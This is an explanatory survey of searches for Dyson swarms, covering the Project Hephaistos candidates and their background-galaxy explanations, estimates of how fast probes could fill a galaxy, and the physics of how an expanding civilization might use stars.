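Three surveys supply most of the data. The European satellite Gaia measures visible light, the ground-based survey 2MASS measured the near infrared, and WISE measured the mid-infrared. Gaia also measures distances, using the small yearly shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. Astronomers use the distance to work out how much light a star emits.

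Astronomers compare the measurements with the same model they use for galaxies, which combines dimmed starlight with waste heat. If a swarm at 300 kelvin covered 10 percent of a star like the Sun, the star's visible light would fall by 10 percent and the brightness at 12 microns would rise about sixtyfold. Around a red dwarf at 3,500 kelvin, the rise would be only about fifteenfold, because cool stars emit more of their light in the infrared.

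Warm dust can also produce extra infrared light, as it does in galaxies. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, point out that their model of a star with a swarm is identical to the standard model of a star with a thin disk of dust, so brightness measurements alone can hardly prove that a swarm exists. Young stars often still have dust from their formation, some older stars have debris disks from collisions between asteroids or comets, and dying stars throw off dust. A detailed spectrum can again help, since Amiri (2026), in *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram*, expects a swarm to lack the silicate feature of dusty disks. The extra infrared light can also come from a distant galaxy directly behind the star, which turned out to be the most important of these alternatives.

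### Limits from IRAS and Gaia

The largest early searches used the Infrared Astronomical Satellite (IRAS), which catalogued about 250,000 sources in 1983. Richard Carrigan published the best known of these searches in 2009. He looked for complete spheres that hide their star and glow at 150 to 500 kelvin. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) recount in *Project Hephaistos I* that fewer than one source in 10,000 had suitable infrared colours. Carrigan also examined about 11,000 spectra and was left with 16 sources, which he called only "somewhat interesting".

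Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial swarms in a much larger sample. In their 2022 paper, Suazo and colleagues calculated how swarms of different sizes and temperatures would change the colours and brightness of real stars. They then counted every star that looked at least that unusual. They made no attempt to remove natural sources, so the counts are ceilings on how common swarms could be. For swarms at 300 kelvin, the ceilings are:

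| Distance from the Sun | Stars in sample | α of 10% or more | α of 50% or more | α of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 326 light-years | 266,000 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Up to 980 light-years | 5.2 million | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Up to 3,260 light-years | 59 million | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Up to 16,300 light-years | 290 million | 1 in 6 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,200 |

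The upper limits rise with distance mainly because WISE cannot detect many of the fainter stars, so a swarm around one of them could go unnoticed. Samples that reach farther also include more star-forming regions and more objects with uncertain distances.

The strictest figure, 1 in 56,000, comes from five objects. All five lie in dusty clouds and are probably young stars. Newer measurements place at least four of them much further away than 326 light-years. The nearby sample may well contain no nearly complete swarm.

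The limits are far weaker for small swarms. Roughly 250,000 swarms that each capture 10 percent of their star's light (an α of 10 percent) could exist within 980 light-years. Below an α of about 1 percent, the method gives no useful limit, because the changes in a star's light are too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between stars. A swarm capturing 1 percent of the Sun's output would still collect more than 200 billion times the power that humanity uses.

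The method also misses complete spheres, because a star whose light was entirely hidden would not appear in Gaia's catalogue and so would not be in the sample. Carrigan's search covers this case, but its sample is only about a thousandth the size of the largest Hephaistos sample.

### Seven unusual red dwarfs

For the 2024 paper, Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars within 980 light-years for individual candidates. They first required a clean WISE detection at both 12 and 22 microns, which left about 320,000 stars. They compared each star with 220,745 models, which combined the measured light of 265 normal stars with simulated swarms at 100 to 700 kelvin. About 11,000 stars matched a model to within 0.2 magnitudes, or roughly 20 percent in brightness. They chose this cut-off partly to keep the list short enough to follow up.

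Many of the 11,000 were stars in glowing clouds of dust. To remove them, the team trained a neural network on 960 images that they had sorted by eye. They also discarded stars with weak infrared signals and those with other signs that their excess infrared light had a natural source, then inspected the remaining images by eye. The seven stars that remained, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, the small, cool, red stars that make up most of the Milky Way's stars.

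In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) checked whether these stars were young enough to have dust left over from their formation. They added three similar stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the 2024 list. A young star is larger than a mature star of the same mass, so its surface gravity is weaker. All ten stars had estimated surface gravities that were normal for mature M dwarfs.

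Korn and colleagues also took spectra of five of the stars (A, D, H, I and J). Young stars that are still pulling in gas emit strongly at a particular red wavelength of hydrogen. Four of the five showed no such emission. Candidate I showed about as much as an ordinary M dwarf observed for comparison, far less than a star pulling in gas would produce.

A debris disk was also hard to reconcile with the data. In the swarm models, the excess infrared light is 6 to 17 percent of each star's output. The debris disk around the M dwarf GJ 581 emits about 0.01 percent of its star's output. Astronomers have found "extreme" debris disks above 1 percent, but nearly all surround stars more like the Sun, and the few M dwarfs known to have them show hydrogen emission, which these candidates lack. If the excess infrared light did come from these stars, even a natural explanation would require a kind of disk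 that nobody had seen before.

### Galaxies behind the stars

WISE has trouble separating objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 microns, or 12 arcseconds apart at 22 microns. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) If a dusty galaxy lies within a few arcseconds of a star, WISE may record the two as one object. The star supplies the visible light and the galaxy most of the mid-infrared light, so together they can look like a star with a Dyson swarm. This confusion is especially easy with M dwarfs, which are so dim that even a faint galaxy can outshine them in the mid-infrared.

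*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the radio observations that provided the first evidence for this explanation. In 2024, three members of the team found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Sharper images in 2025 showed that the source near G was an active galactic nucleus more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The 12- and 22-micron light came from the galaxy's position, while the shorter infrared wavelengths came from the star's. The galaxy is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, a rare type in which thick dust hides the active nucleus in visible light and glows brightly in the mid-infrared.

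In the 2026 study, Ren and colleagues applied a similar test to the other nine candidates. They calculated where each star was when WISE observed it in 2010 and measured how far the centre of the infrared light was from that point. They also searched deeper archival images for faint galaxies.

For candidate B, the centre of the 12-micron light was 2.7 arcseconds from the star but only 0.5 from a radio source. For candidate C, it was 3.8 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from a faint object that is probably a galaxy. A radio source with a spectrum typical of an active galactic nucleus was so close to candidate A that the images could not separate the two. H and J had nearby objects that could have produced the infrared light, but none was at the right position. For D, E, F and I, the evidence of a background galaxy was weak.

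An offset alone is not strong evidence. Ren and colleagues measured 155 other M dwarfs in the same way and found that offsets of 2 or 3 arcseconds were common at 12 microns, so candidate C's offset was not unusual. Some of the comparison stars may also have galaxies behind them, since the team chose them from the roughly 1 percent of M dwarfs that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths. The main evidence for B and C is the match between the infrared light and an object found independently.

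The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) then provided a much more direct test. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used it to observe candidates D and E, two of the four stars for which the archival evidence was weak. Each had a galaxy about one arcsecond away. A swarm with the temperature and brightness inferred for these candidates would be at most about 0.01 arcseconds across, so even in JWST images its heat would appear to come from the star itself.

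The star in candidate D supplied about 80 percent of the light at 5.6 microns, but only about 10 percent at 10 microns and 2 percent at 15 microns. The galaxy behind it supplied the rest. That galaxy's spectrum shows that its light has been travelling for more than seven billion years, and the galaxy resembles a hot dust-obscured galaxy. The galaxy behind E is closer and is forming stars rapidly, so more than one type of galaxy can produce a false candidate.

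JWST observations explained both excesses, but they tested for smaller swarms better around D than around E. At 10 microns, Zackrisson and colleagues could separate D's star from the galaxy behind it, and the star was roughly as bright as a normal M dwarf. A swarm at 180 kelvin with an α of 1 percent would have made it about a quarter brighter, and the measurement uncertainty was only about 10 percent. E's star lies in front of a bright part of its background galaxy, and they could isolate its light only at 5.6 microns, where such a cool swarm would be barely detectable. WISE had also measured E as about three times brighter at 22 microns than the JWST spectrum implies. The cause is unclear, though the team suspects that the two measurements treated the area around the source differently.

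### Why so many false candidates passed

In 2024, Suazo and colleagues concluded that background galaxies could explain only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that a suitable galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of about one star in 80,000. They applied this rate only to the stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments.

Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars were on the list only because a galaxy behind them had made them bright enough for WISE to detect. The calculation should therefore have started with all five million stars, which gives about 60 alignments. Later steps would have removed many of these, but seven could easily have remained.

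It is less certain that hot dust-obscured galaxies alone could account for all seven candidates. That would require at least one for every two square degrees of sky, about 16 times the density in the main published sample. But most of the galaxies needed here would be fainter than those in that sample, and fainter ones should be more common. Zackrisson and colleagues think these fainter galaxies could plausibly make up the difference.

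### Which candidates remain open

Five of the seven original candidates now have a good natural explanation, supported by direct observations for D, E and G and by strong archival evidence for B and C. A probably has one too, so F is the only original candidate without a likely natural explanation. The table gives the swarm that best fitted each star's original data.

| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Fitted α | Fitted temperature | Evidence for a background galaxy |
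|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 8% | 138 K | Suggestive: radio source almost aligned with the star |
| B | 690 | 7% | 275 K | Strong: infrared light matches a radio source |
| C | 716 | 14% | 187 K | Strong: infrared light matches a probable galaxy |
| D | 690 | 16% | 178 K | Confirmed by JWST |
| E | 896 | 8% | 180 K | Confirmed by JWST |
| F | 864 | 17% | 176 K | Weak |
| G | 815 | 13% | 100 K | Confirmed by radio observations |
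| H | 882 | 10% | 130 K | Ambiguous |
| I | 552 | 15% | 99 K | Weak |
| J | 940 | 6% | 114 K | Ambiguous |

The archival tests found only weak evidence of galaxies behind F and I, but that gives little support to a swarm, because the same tests missed the galaxies behind D and E. H, I and J were doubtful from the start because their infrared signals were too faint for the original selection. Korn and colleagues now regard red background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten stars. The JWST programme that observed D and E also includes A, but not F or I.

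Even if all ten prove to be chance alignments, other stars in the sample could still have swarms. The first step of the 2024 search removed about 94 percent of the five million stars, most of them because WISE had not detected them at both long wavelengths. A swarm around a faint or distant M dwarf could easily be too dim for WISE to detect. Later steps removed stars in dusty clouds whether or not they had swarms.

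## Calculations of how fast a galaxy could be filled

An untouched galaxy is stronger evidence against expansion if expansion is fast. If a civilization needed ten billion years, roughly the age of the Milky Way, to spread through its galaxy, a galaxy could contain several expanders and still look natural. If ten million years were enough, nearly every galaxy that had ever produced an expander would be full by now. N, the number of civilizations in the formula for expected detections, would then include every civilization that had ever arisen in a galaxy, and a single expander among them would be enough to change the galaxy.

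### Hart's and Tipler's arguments

The best-known calculation of this kind, in the astronomer Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), concerned the solar system. Hart started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He thought the likely reason was that our galaxy has no others, and he argued against four other explanations.

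One explanation for why aliens have not come to Earth is that travel between stars is impractical. Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship could travel at a tenth of the speed of light if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, including the fuel for stopping. A second explanation is that aliens choose not to come. Hart replied that this would have to be true of every civilization at every stage of its history, since a civilization devoted to contemplation in 600,000 BC might have lost interest in it by 599,000 BC.

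The third alternative is that nobody has had time to reach us. At a tenth of light speed, settlers would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused at each stop for as long as the trip there had taken. Any civilization that set out more than two million years ago should therefore be here. Two million years is one five-thousandth of the galaxy's age, so Hart thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first star-travelling species had appeared so shortly before us. The last alternative is that visitors came and left, but then every later civilization must also have chosen not to stay.

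Hart's reply about motives is strong only if there are many civilizations. If each has an even chance of staying at home for good, the chance that all of them do is about one in a thousand for ten civilizations, but one in four for two. The coincidence argument also assumes that civilizations could have arisen at any point in the galaxy's history. The spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams (2026) describes a suggestion by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts could have set back life on many planets at once. Several civilizations might then appear at about the same time.

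The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument in 1980 by replacing settlers with machines. *More Recent Developments*, a history of such machines, quotes his assumption that any species interested in interstellar communication would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor". This machine would have roughly human intelligence and could build anything, including copies of itself, from local material, so the species would pay only for the first few probes. Tipler calculated that with the rockets of his day, such machines could explore or settle the whole galaxy in under 300 million years.

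Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) review the replies in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*. Robert Freitas, who had designed a self-replicating probe, objected that the argument assumes that aliens would launch probes, that some would still be near the Sun, and that humans would already have spotted them. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that nobody would build such dangerous machines. They also calculated that settlers with low population growth might need longer than the age of the galaxy to fill it.

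A species might also launch probes without meaning to. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, suggests that even if most aliens are "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", one of them could carelessly build a superintelligence that expands.

### The time to cross a galaxy

Suppose a galaxy is W light-years wide, and probes cross it in trips of h light-years at speed v, given as a fraction of light speed. If they stop for s years after each trip to build new probes, the crossing takes

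T = W/v + (W/h) × s

Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in trips of 10 light-years takes 10,000 stops. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) notes that Freitas's 1980 design needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. The table also shows stops ten times as long.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | One trip | Crossing without stops | With 500-year stops | With 5,000-year stops |
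|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,000 years | 100 million years | 105 million years | 150 million years |
| 0.01 | 1,000 years | 10 million years | 15 million years | 60 million years |
| 0.1 | 100 years | 1 million years | 6 million years | 51 million years |

The slowest of these crossings takes 1.5 percent of the galaxy's age. A crossing would take ten billion years only if each stop lasted about a million years. Real routes would be less direct. Eric Jones ran a simulation in 1978 in which population growth drove settlement, and the frontier advanced at only 6 percent of the ships' speed. At that rate, the frontier would still cross the galaxy in about 17 million years if the ships travelled at a tenth of light speed. Jason Wright calculated that probes could reach every star within two billion years even at speeds like that of the Voyager spacecraft.

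The probes must also reach the remaining stars behind the frontier, but this needn't take long. If the number of settled systems keeps doubling, it grows from one to 100 billion in about 37 doublings. Each doubling would have to take 270 million years for the process to last as long as the galaxy has existed.

### Simulations with moving stars

These estimates assume there is always another suitable star within range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested what happens when probes have a limited range and only some stars are worth settling. They simulated boxes of space, each containing 10,000 suitable systems moving at random at about 30 kilometres per second, as stars near the Sun do. Each settled system sent a probe to the unsettled system it could reach soonest, then built another probe.

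If the stars stood still, settlement would spread freely only where a typical system had about four suitable neighbours within range. If probes had a range of 10 light-years and stars were as dense as they are near the Sun, nearly 40 percent of the stars would have to be suitable. If far fewer were suitable, the settlers would be stranded in small groups.

But stars move, so stranded settlers can wait for another suitable star to drift into range while their own star carries them to new parts of the galaxy. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second and would travel 100,000 light-years in 300 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore give 300 million years as an upper limit on the crossing time, however slow the probes and however rare the suitable stars. This part of their model assumes that settlements never die out, which is a strong assumption when they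 may have to wait a very long time for the next star.

*The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2021) then simulated a whole galaxy like the Milky Way. Technology spread through it quickly, even though ships left rarely and had short ranges. The galaxy's rotation, which the earlier model had left out, helped spread the settlements.

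### Settlements that die out

In the second part of the 2019 study, settlements last for a limited time and then stop launching probes, perhaps because of a disaster or a permanent change of culture. New settlements replace those that die, and the settled share of suitable systems levels off at

X = 1 − T_launch / T_life

where T_launch is the average time a settlement needs to launch a probe at a suitable target, and T_life is how long it lasts. If settlements launch every 100,000 years and last a million, 90 percent of suitable systems are settled at any time. If they last 110,000 years, the share falls to 9 percent, and if they last less than 100,000, they should all die out.

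In one simulation, settlements lasted 125,000 years but launched only about every 210,000 years. They should have disappeared according to the formula, but clusters of neighbouring systems persisted because each could resettle the others after their settlements died. Large regions between the clusters stayed empty. In a run of this kind, a given system had about an 89 percent chance of going at least a million years without being settled.

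Fact A therefore doesn't prove that the galaxy is empty. The Sun could lie in one of these gaps, or the settlers might have passed it by. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) points out that settlers who wanted only M dwarfs could occupy 73 percent of the galaxy's stars without settling around a star like the Sun.

Sparse, short-lived settlements could also go undetected in an infrared survey, because they might capture very little of their galaxy's light. But this is a poor defence of the expansion claim, which concerns agents with strong reasons to preserve themselves and keep spreading. If their settlements usually died within 100,000 years, either something outside the agents' control was destroying the settlements or the agents lacked those reasons.

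### Why half-filled galaxies should be rare

If settlements last, a galaxy spends little time partly filled. Suppose expanders start at random times over the past five billion years and each takes ten million years to fill its galaxy. About one in 500 of the affected galaxies would be partly filled today. If filling takes 300 million years, the share is 6 percent.

Zackrisson and colleagues simulated such a wave for their 2015 study of dim galaxies. It moved faster where stars were close together, and once it began to spread through the crowded central bulge, the galaxy was half filled within a few million years. A wave that stalled could leave a galaxy half filled for much longer. The darkened regions might look like lanes of dust, although they would not redden the light from stars behind them as dust does. Curtis and colleagues note that fitting different parts of a galaxy separately,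 as they did with M77, could also reveal a civilization that had spread through only part of it.

Construction need not add much delay after the probes arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that automated factories, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, could turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors in 31 years. The work would speed up because each new collector would supply power for making more.

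Surveys should therefore find mostly galaxies that are either untouched or already at whatever level of energy use their expanders settle on. The delay in light reaching us matters little for the nearest galaxies. Even at 300 million light-years, we miss only about the last 3 percent of a ten-billion-year history. A bigger limitation is that the surveys are poor at detecting galaxies where structures intercept only a small fraction of the starlight.

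### Launching probes at other galaxies

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that an agent able to settle its own galaxy could also reach millions of other galaxies. They assumed each probe would carry a self-replicating payload of 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit for the payload was 500 tonnes, the figure from Freitas's design.

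A fixed launcher powered by a Dyson swarm would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only for stopping, and this fuel would make up most of their mass. Armstrong and Sandberg considered three kinds of rocket, each with its own cruising speed. They assumed that the swarm converts a third of the Sun's light into usable energy and that the launcher wastes half of that.

| Cruising speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Swarm output needed for all launches |
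|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The extra probes allow for collisions with dust. With 500-tonne payloads, the launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short compared with the journeys.

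Running the calculation backwards gives the number of galaxies from which probes could already have arrived. At half the speed of light, there are about 2.6 million such galaxies if the probes left two billion years ago. At 99 percent of light speed, with departures five billion years ago, there are 388 million. (David Kipping has since modelled this spread between galaxies as a kind of infection, Universe Today reports.)

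If probes can travel between galaxies, the state of our own galaxy is evidence about many other galaxies too. If one galaxy in a million had produced an expander by two billion years ago, probes travelling at half the speed of light should have reached us from two or three of them. The chance that none had reached us would be about 8 percent. At that rate, a survey of 100,000 galaxies would probably contain no expander.

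However, a civilization could reach a galaxy without being detected. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that it might occupy other galaxies only to keep rivals from using them, and that its probes could stay inconspicuous. We could also hardly fail to find expanders absent from our surroundings, since no one would be here to look if they had used up the solar system long ago.

### Engineering that nobody has tested

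All of these calculations depend on machines that nobody has built, and those machines must first be able to copy themselves reliably. If probes cross the galaxy in 10-light-year trips and copy themselves after each one, reaching the far side takes about 10,000 successive copies. If one copy in 10,000 has a fatal, uncorrected error, only 37 percent of such lineages get that far, though others could fill the gaps. Nonfatal errors could be worse, because the machines might evolve new behaviour or prey on one another. The engineer Alex Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), proposes a built-in counter that stops each line after a set number of copies, but accepts that preventing runaway copying would need several more safeguards. Armstrong and Sandberg largely avoid the problem by sending probes straight to their targets, so two or three generations are enough.

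Direct flights make the second requirement harder to meet, because a probe may have to survive hundreds of millions of years in space. Ellery reports that Gregory Matloff considers the stability of computer memory an unresolved problem even for flights between stars, but adds that other work has addressed some of the difficulties of such long flights. Dust is another danger. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact equal to a grenade blast and can fold up to present an area of one square centimetre. They warn that ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to leave our local group of galaxies, but their own formula implies that 40 probes per target would still be enough out to about 1.3 billion light-years, a tenth of the original distance.

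The third requirement is stopping. A rocket's mass before braking, divided by its mass afterwards, is

exp(artanh(v) / u)

where v is the cruising speed and u is the exhaust speed, both as fractions of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket has a u of about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light takes roughly a million times the payload's mass. If u were half as large, the ratio would be about a trillion. Launching the heavier probes would take only some 50 years of the swarm's output, but the fuel would amount to about 2,000 times all the uranium that they estimate Mercury contains. They consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of their design.

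Slower probes need much less fuel to stop. At a hundredth of light speed, the same fission rocket needs fuel equal to about 30 percent of the mass it brings to rest, and at a thousandth it needs less than 3 percent. Both speeds are fast enough to cross a galaxy in a small part of its lifetime. But each 10 light-years takes 1,000 years at the higher speed and 10,000 at the lower, and the machine has to keep working throughout the flight or be able to restart.

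If even slow probes always fail, every galaxy would look natural no matter how much its inhabitants wanted to expand, and only searches of individual stars could find their swarms.

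## Whether capturing all starlight is the best use of a star

If the probes work, an agent could eventually control billions of stars. Most searches assume it would surround them with collectors, which would glow in the infrared. But an agent that wants as much energy or computation as possible might have a better use for a star, and some alternatives would give off little heat.

### The energy that stars waste

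The case for capturing starlight early is that stars burn whether or not anyone uses the light. The Sun turns about 4.3 million tonnes of mass into light every second, and nearly all of that light leaves the solar system for good. An agent that reaches a star a million years later loses a million years of the star's output.

However, this light is a tiny part of the energy in a star, because mass is a form of energy. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 percent of its mass-energy over its lifetime. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7 percent of the fuel's mass into energy, and a star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant.

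Matter falling into a black hole can release far more. The gas spirals inward through a disk, where friction heats it until it glows. It keeps losing energy until it reaches the innermost stable orbit, then drops in. According to general relativity, gas at that orbit around a black hole that doesn't rotate has given up 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7 percent, of its mass-energy. Around a black hole spinning as fast as possible, the orbit is much closer in and the figure is 1 − 1/√3, or 42 percent. (Light that falls back into the hole keeps its spin slightly below the maximum, so the practical limit is nearer 30 percent.)

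| Process | Share of mass-energy released | How long the Sun's mass could supply its present output |
|---|---|---|
| Natural burning | 0.07% | 10 billion years |
| Fusing all the hydrogen into helium | 0.5% | 75 billion years |
| Feeding a non-rotating black hole | 5.7% | 850 billion years |
| Feeding a black hole at maximum spin | 42% | 6.3 trillion years |

An agent that could feed stars to black holes would lose very little by letting them burn for a while. The Sun radiates about 0.007 percent of its mass-energy in a billion years. An agent limited to fusion would lose more than 1 percent of its usable energy over the same period.

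A small loss may still be worth preventing. By Bostrom's reasoning, an agent should collect any energy that is worth more to it than the resources needed to collect it, and a thin swarm would soon collect more energy than it took to build. But a swarm can store very little of its star's output, so the agent would have to use most of the energy as it arrived, whereas unburnt hydrogen would remain available for later.

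### Putting out the stars

An agent that wanted to save fuel could remove gas from its stars, an idea called star lifting that David Criswell proposed in 1985. It could, for example, heat patches of a star's surface with reflected light and steer the escaping gas with magnetic fields. Lifting a kilogram of gas away from the Sun takes about 190 billion joules, so the Sun's entire light output could lift nearly the mass of the Moon each year. Removing half of the Sun would take at least 16 million years, and probably longer because the Sun would dim as it shrank.

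Smaller stars burn their fuel much more slowly, because a star's luminosity rises with roughly the fourth power of its mass. Halving the mass cuts the output to about a sixteenth and makes the remaining fuel last about eight times as long. A body below about 8 percent of the Sun's mass can't sustain hydrogen fusion. An agent could store its gas in bodies below that mass and feed them to a black hole when it needed power.

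A galaxy whose stars had been put out would have nearly the same gravity as before but almost no starlight and little waste heat, so an infrared survey would miss it. The search by Zackrisson and colleagues for galaxies too dim for their rotation is a better test, but it would also miss a galaxy that had gone almost completely dark. Astronomers would have to find such a galaxy through its gravity, which would bend the light of objects behind it and pull on its neighbours, or through any gas left between its stars.

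Sandberg and colleagues rule out the possibility that anyone is stopping fusion in stars, or collecting its light, on a large scale. That conclusion is fair for the Milky Way and other well-studied galaxies, whose stars plainly still shine, but less secure for galaxies that might have gone completely dark.

Power from black holes could be either conspicuous or nearly invisible. The pressure of the light a black hole gives off limits how fast it can take in gas. At that limit, a hole with ten times the Sun's mass shines about 330,000 times as brightly as the Sun, with much of the light in X-rays. If an agent captured and used this energy, it would give off the same amount of power as waste heat, but the stars would not dim. The survey by Griffith and colleagues rules out warm waste heat only where it exceeds 5.7 times a galaxy's starlight.

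An agent could also feed the black hole slowly. Surveys detect power, which is energy used per second, not the energy an agent has stored. If an agent extracted 42 percent of the Sun's mass-energy and spread its use over a quadrillion years, its average power would be less than 1 percent of the Sun's present output.

### Computing with a star

For an agent that mainly wants to compute, temperature matters as well as energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

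E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature at which the computer gives off its heat. The minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 kelvin and a tenth of that at 30 kelvin. With the full output of the Sun, a computer could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at 300 kelvin and 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ at 30 kelvin.

However, the colder computer needs a radiator with 10,000 times the area, because the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature.

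Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out what this means for Dyson spheres. The maximum rate of computation is

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_star)

where L is the star's luminosity and T_star is its surface temperature. The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away more entropy (disorder) than heat flowing into an ordinary object at the same temperature. The last factor is the familiar limit on the efficiency of a heat engine. For the Sun, the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at 300 kelvin and 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ at 30 kelvin, so the 10,000-fold increase in area buys slightly more than a tenfold increase in computation. Doubling the mass of a large sphere adds only about 20 percent.

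Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. A sphere of the same thickness would need about three Earth masses at 300 kelvin and nearly 30,000 at 30 kelvin. The larger figure is more than 60 times the combined mass of the planets and about 9 percent of the Sun's mass.

As long as unclaimed stars are within reach, an expanding agent would do better to use that much material to build 10,000 warm spheres around 10,000 stars. It could then do 10,000 times as much computation, instead of the ten times it would gain by cooling a single sphere. This strengthens the prediction of a visible glow, because infrared surveys detect warm spheres best.

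A civilization with too little material to surround even one star would do best to place its collectors close to the star, where the light is most intense. Wright calculates that the ideal distance for a single small collector is about 1.6 times the star's radius. No known material could survive the heat there, so collectors would have to stay somewhat further out. A swarm built this way might glow in the near infrared or even in visible light, at shorter wavelengths than most searches have examined.

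Wright also tested the Matrioshka brain, a popular design that Robert Bradbury described in the 1990s. It consists of nested shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. At the Landauer limit, the total amount of computation depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell, so a single outer shell could do as much as all the shells together.

Nested shells do help with activities such as life support, because a colder shell can reuse heat from a warmer one. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could together do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output. An outside observer would see only the heat of the coldest shell, which would be much too cold for WISE to detect. But around the Sun, that shell would have to be about 1,550 times as far out as the Earth. It would also have to be extremely thin, because a shell one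 centimetre thick would need seven times the Sun's mass.

### Enclosing only the dim stars

The amount of material needed might also lead an agent to build swarms around some stars and not others. A swarm around a red giant would need far more material than one around the Sun, and the giant's system might contain no more than ours.

In *Sunscreen*, Lacki (2018) calculated how a galaxy would look if its inhabitants enclosed only the stars below a certain luminosity. The modeled galaxies ranged from those still forming stars to those that stopped long ago.

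| Enclosed stars | Starlight that still escapes |
|---|---|
| Dimmer than the Sun | 80–99.9% |
| Dimmer than 10 Suns | 64–99.7% |
| Dimmer than 100 Suns | 41–98% |
| Dimmer than 1,000 Suns | 16–92% |

The lowest percentages are for old galaxies, and the highest are for galaxies with many bright young stars. If the inhabitants enclosed only stars dimmer than the Sun, the galaxy's colours would barely change. Counting individual stars wouldn't help much either, because even in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, such stars are too faint for the Hubble Space Telescope's most thorough survey to detect. The colours become unnatural only when the brightness limit for enclosed stars exceeds about 30 Suns. Old galaxies then look too red, while star-forming ones turn as blue as quasars but remain much dimmer.

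Lacki's reason for this strategy is the resources that building requires. Curtis and colleagues point out that dim stars are also more numerous and last much longer. Amiri notes that red dwarfs burn for trillions of years.

The enclosed stars would still produce heat, and in an old galaxy up to a fifth of the starlight would come out as infrared. If the swarms were warm, Curtis and colleagues' method would probably detect this. In a star-forming spiral, the share would be smaller and the method is less sensitive, so the swarms could easily go unnoticed.

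This strategy makes sense for an agent that is short of material or willing to wait, but it makes less sense for one that wants to prevent waste. Stars of all sizes radiate a similar share of their mass, but bright stars do so much faster, so they are the most urgent to capture. A shortage of material may not prevent this, because thin collectors need far less material than habitats.

### Swarms that grind themselves to dust

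Swarms may also be hard to see because they don't last. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that collisions would eventually turn an unsteered swarm entirely to dust. Its pieces cross one another's paths at tens of kilometres per second, and each collision can produce hundreds of fragments that hit other pieces.

If the orbits are random, the time before a typical piece is hit is roughly the orbital period divided by the covering fraction. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, Lacki's more exact figure is about two months. Because fragments from collisions multiply so quickly, the swarm could destroy itself in about two days. A swarm in the warm zone around a red dwarf could be destroyed in ten minutes.

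Sensible builders would arrange the pieces of a swarm in circular belts that don't cross, but the gravity of nearby planets and stars would slowly distort the belts until they overlapped. Jupiter's gravity would destroy an untended swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years. A swarm of heavy habitats would disrupt itself through its own gravity within thousands of years. Lacki concludes that most untended swarms would last no more than a few million years.

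That is about as long as a fast civilization would need to cross its galaxy. Lacki therefore considers a galaxy in which a wave of destruction follows close behind the wave of settlement. At any moment, only a thin layer of stars between the two waves would glow.

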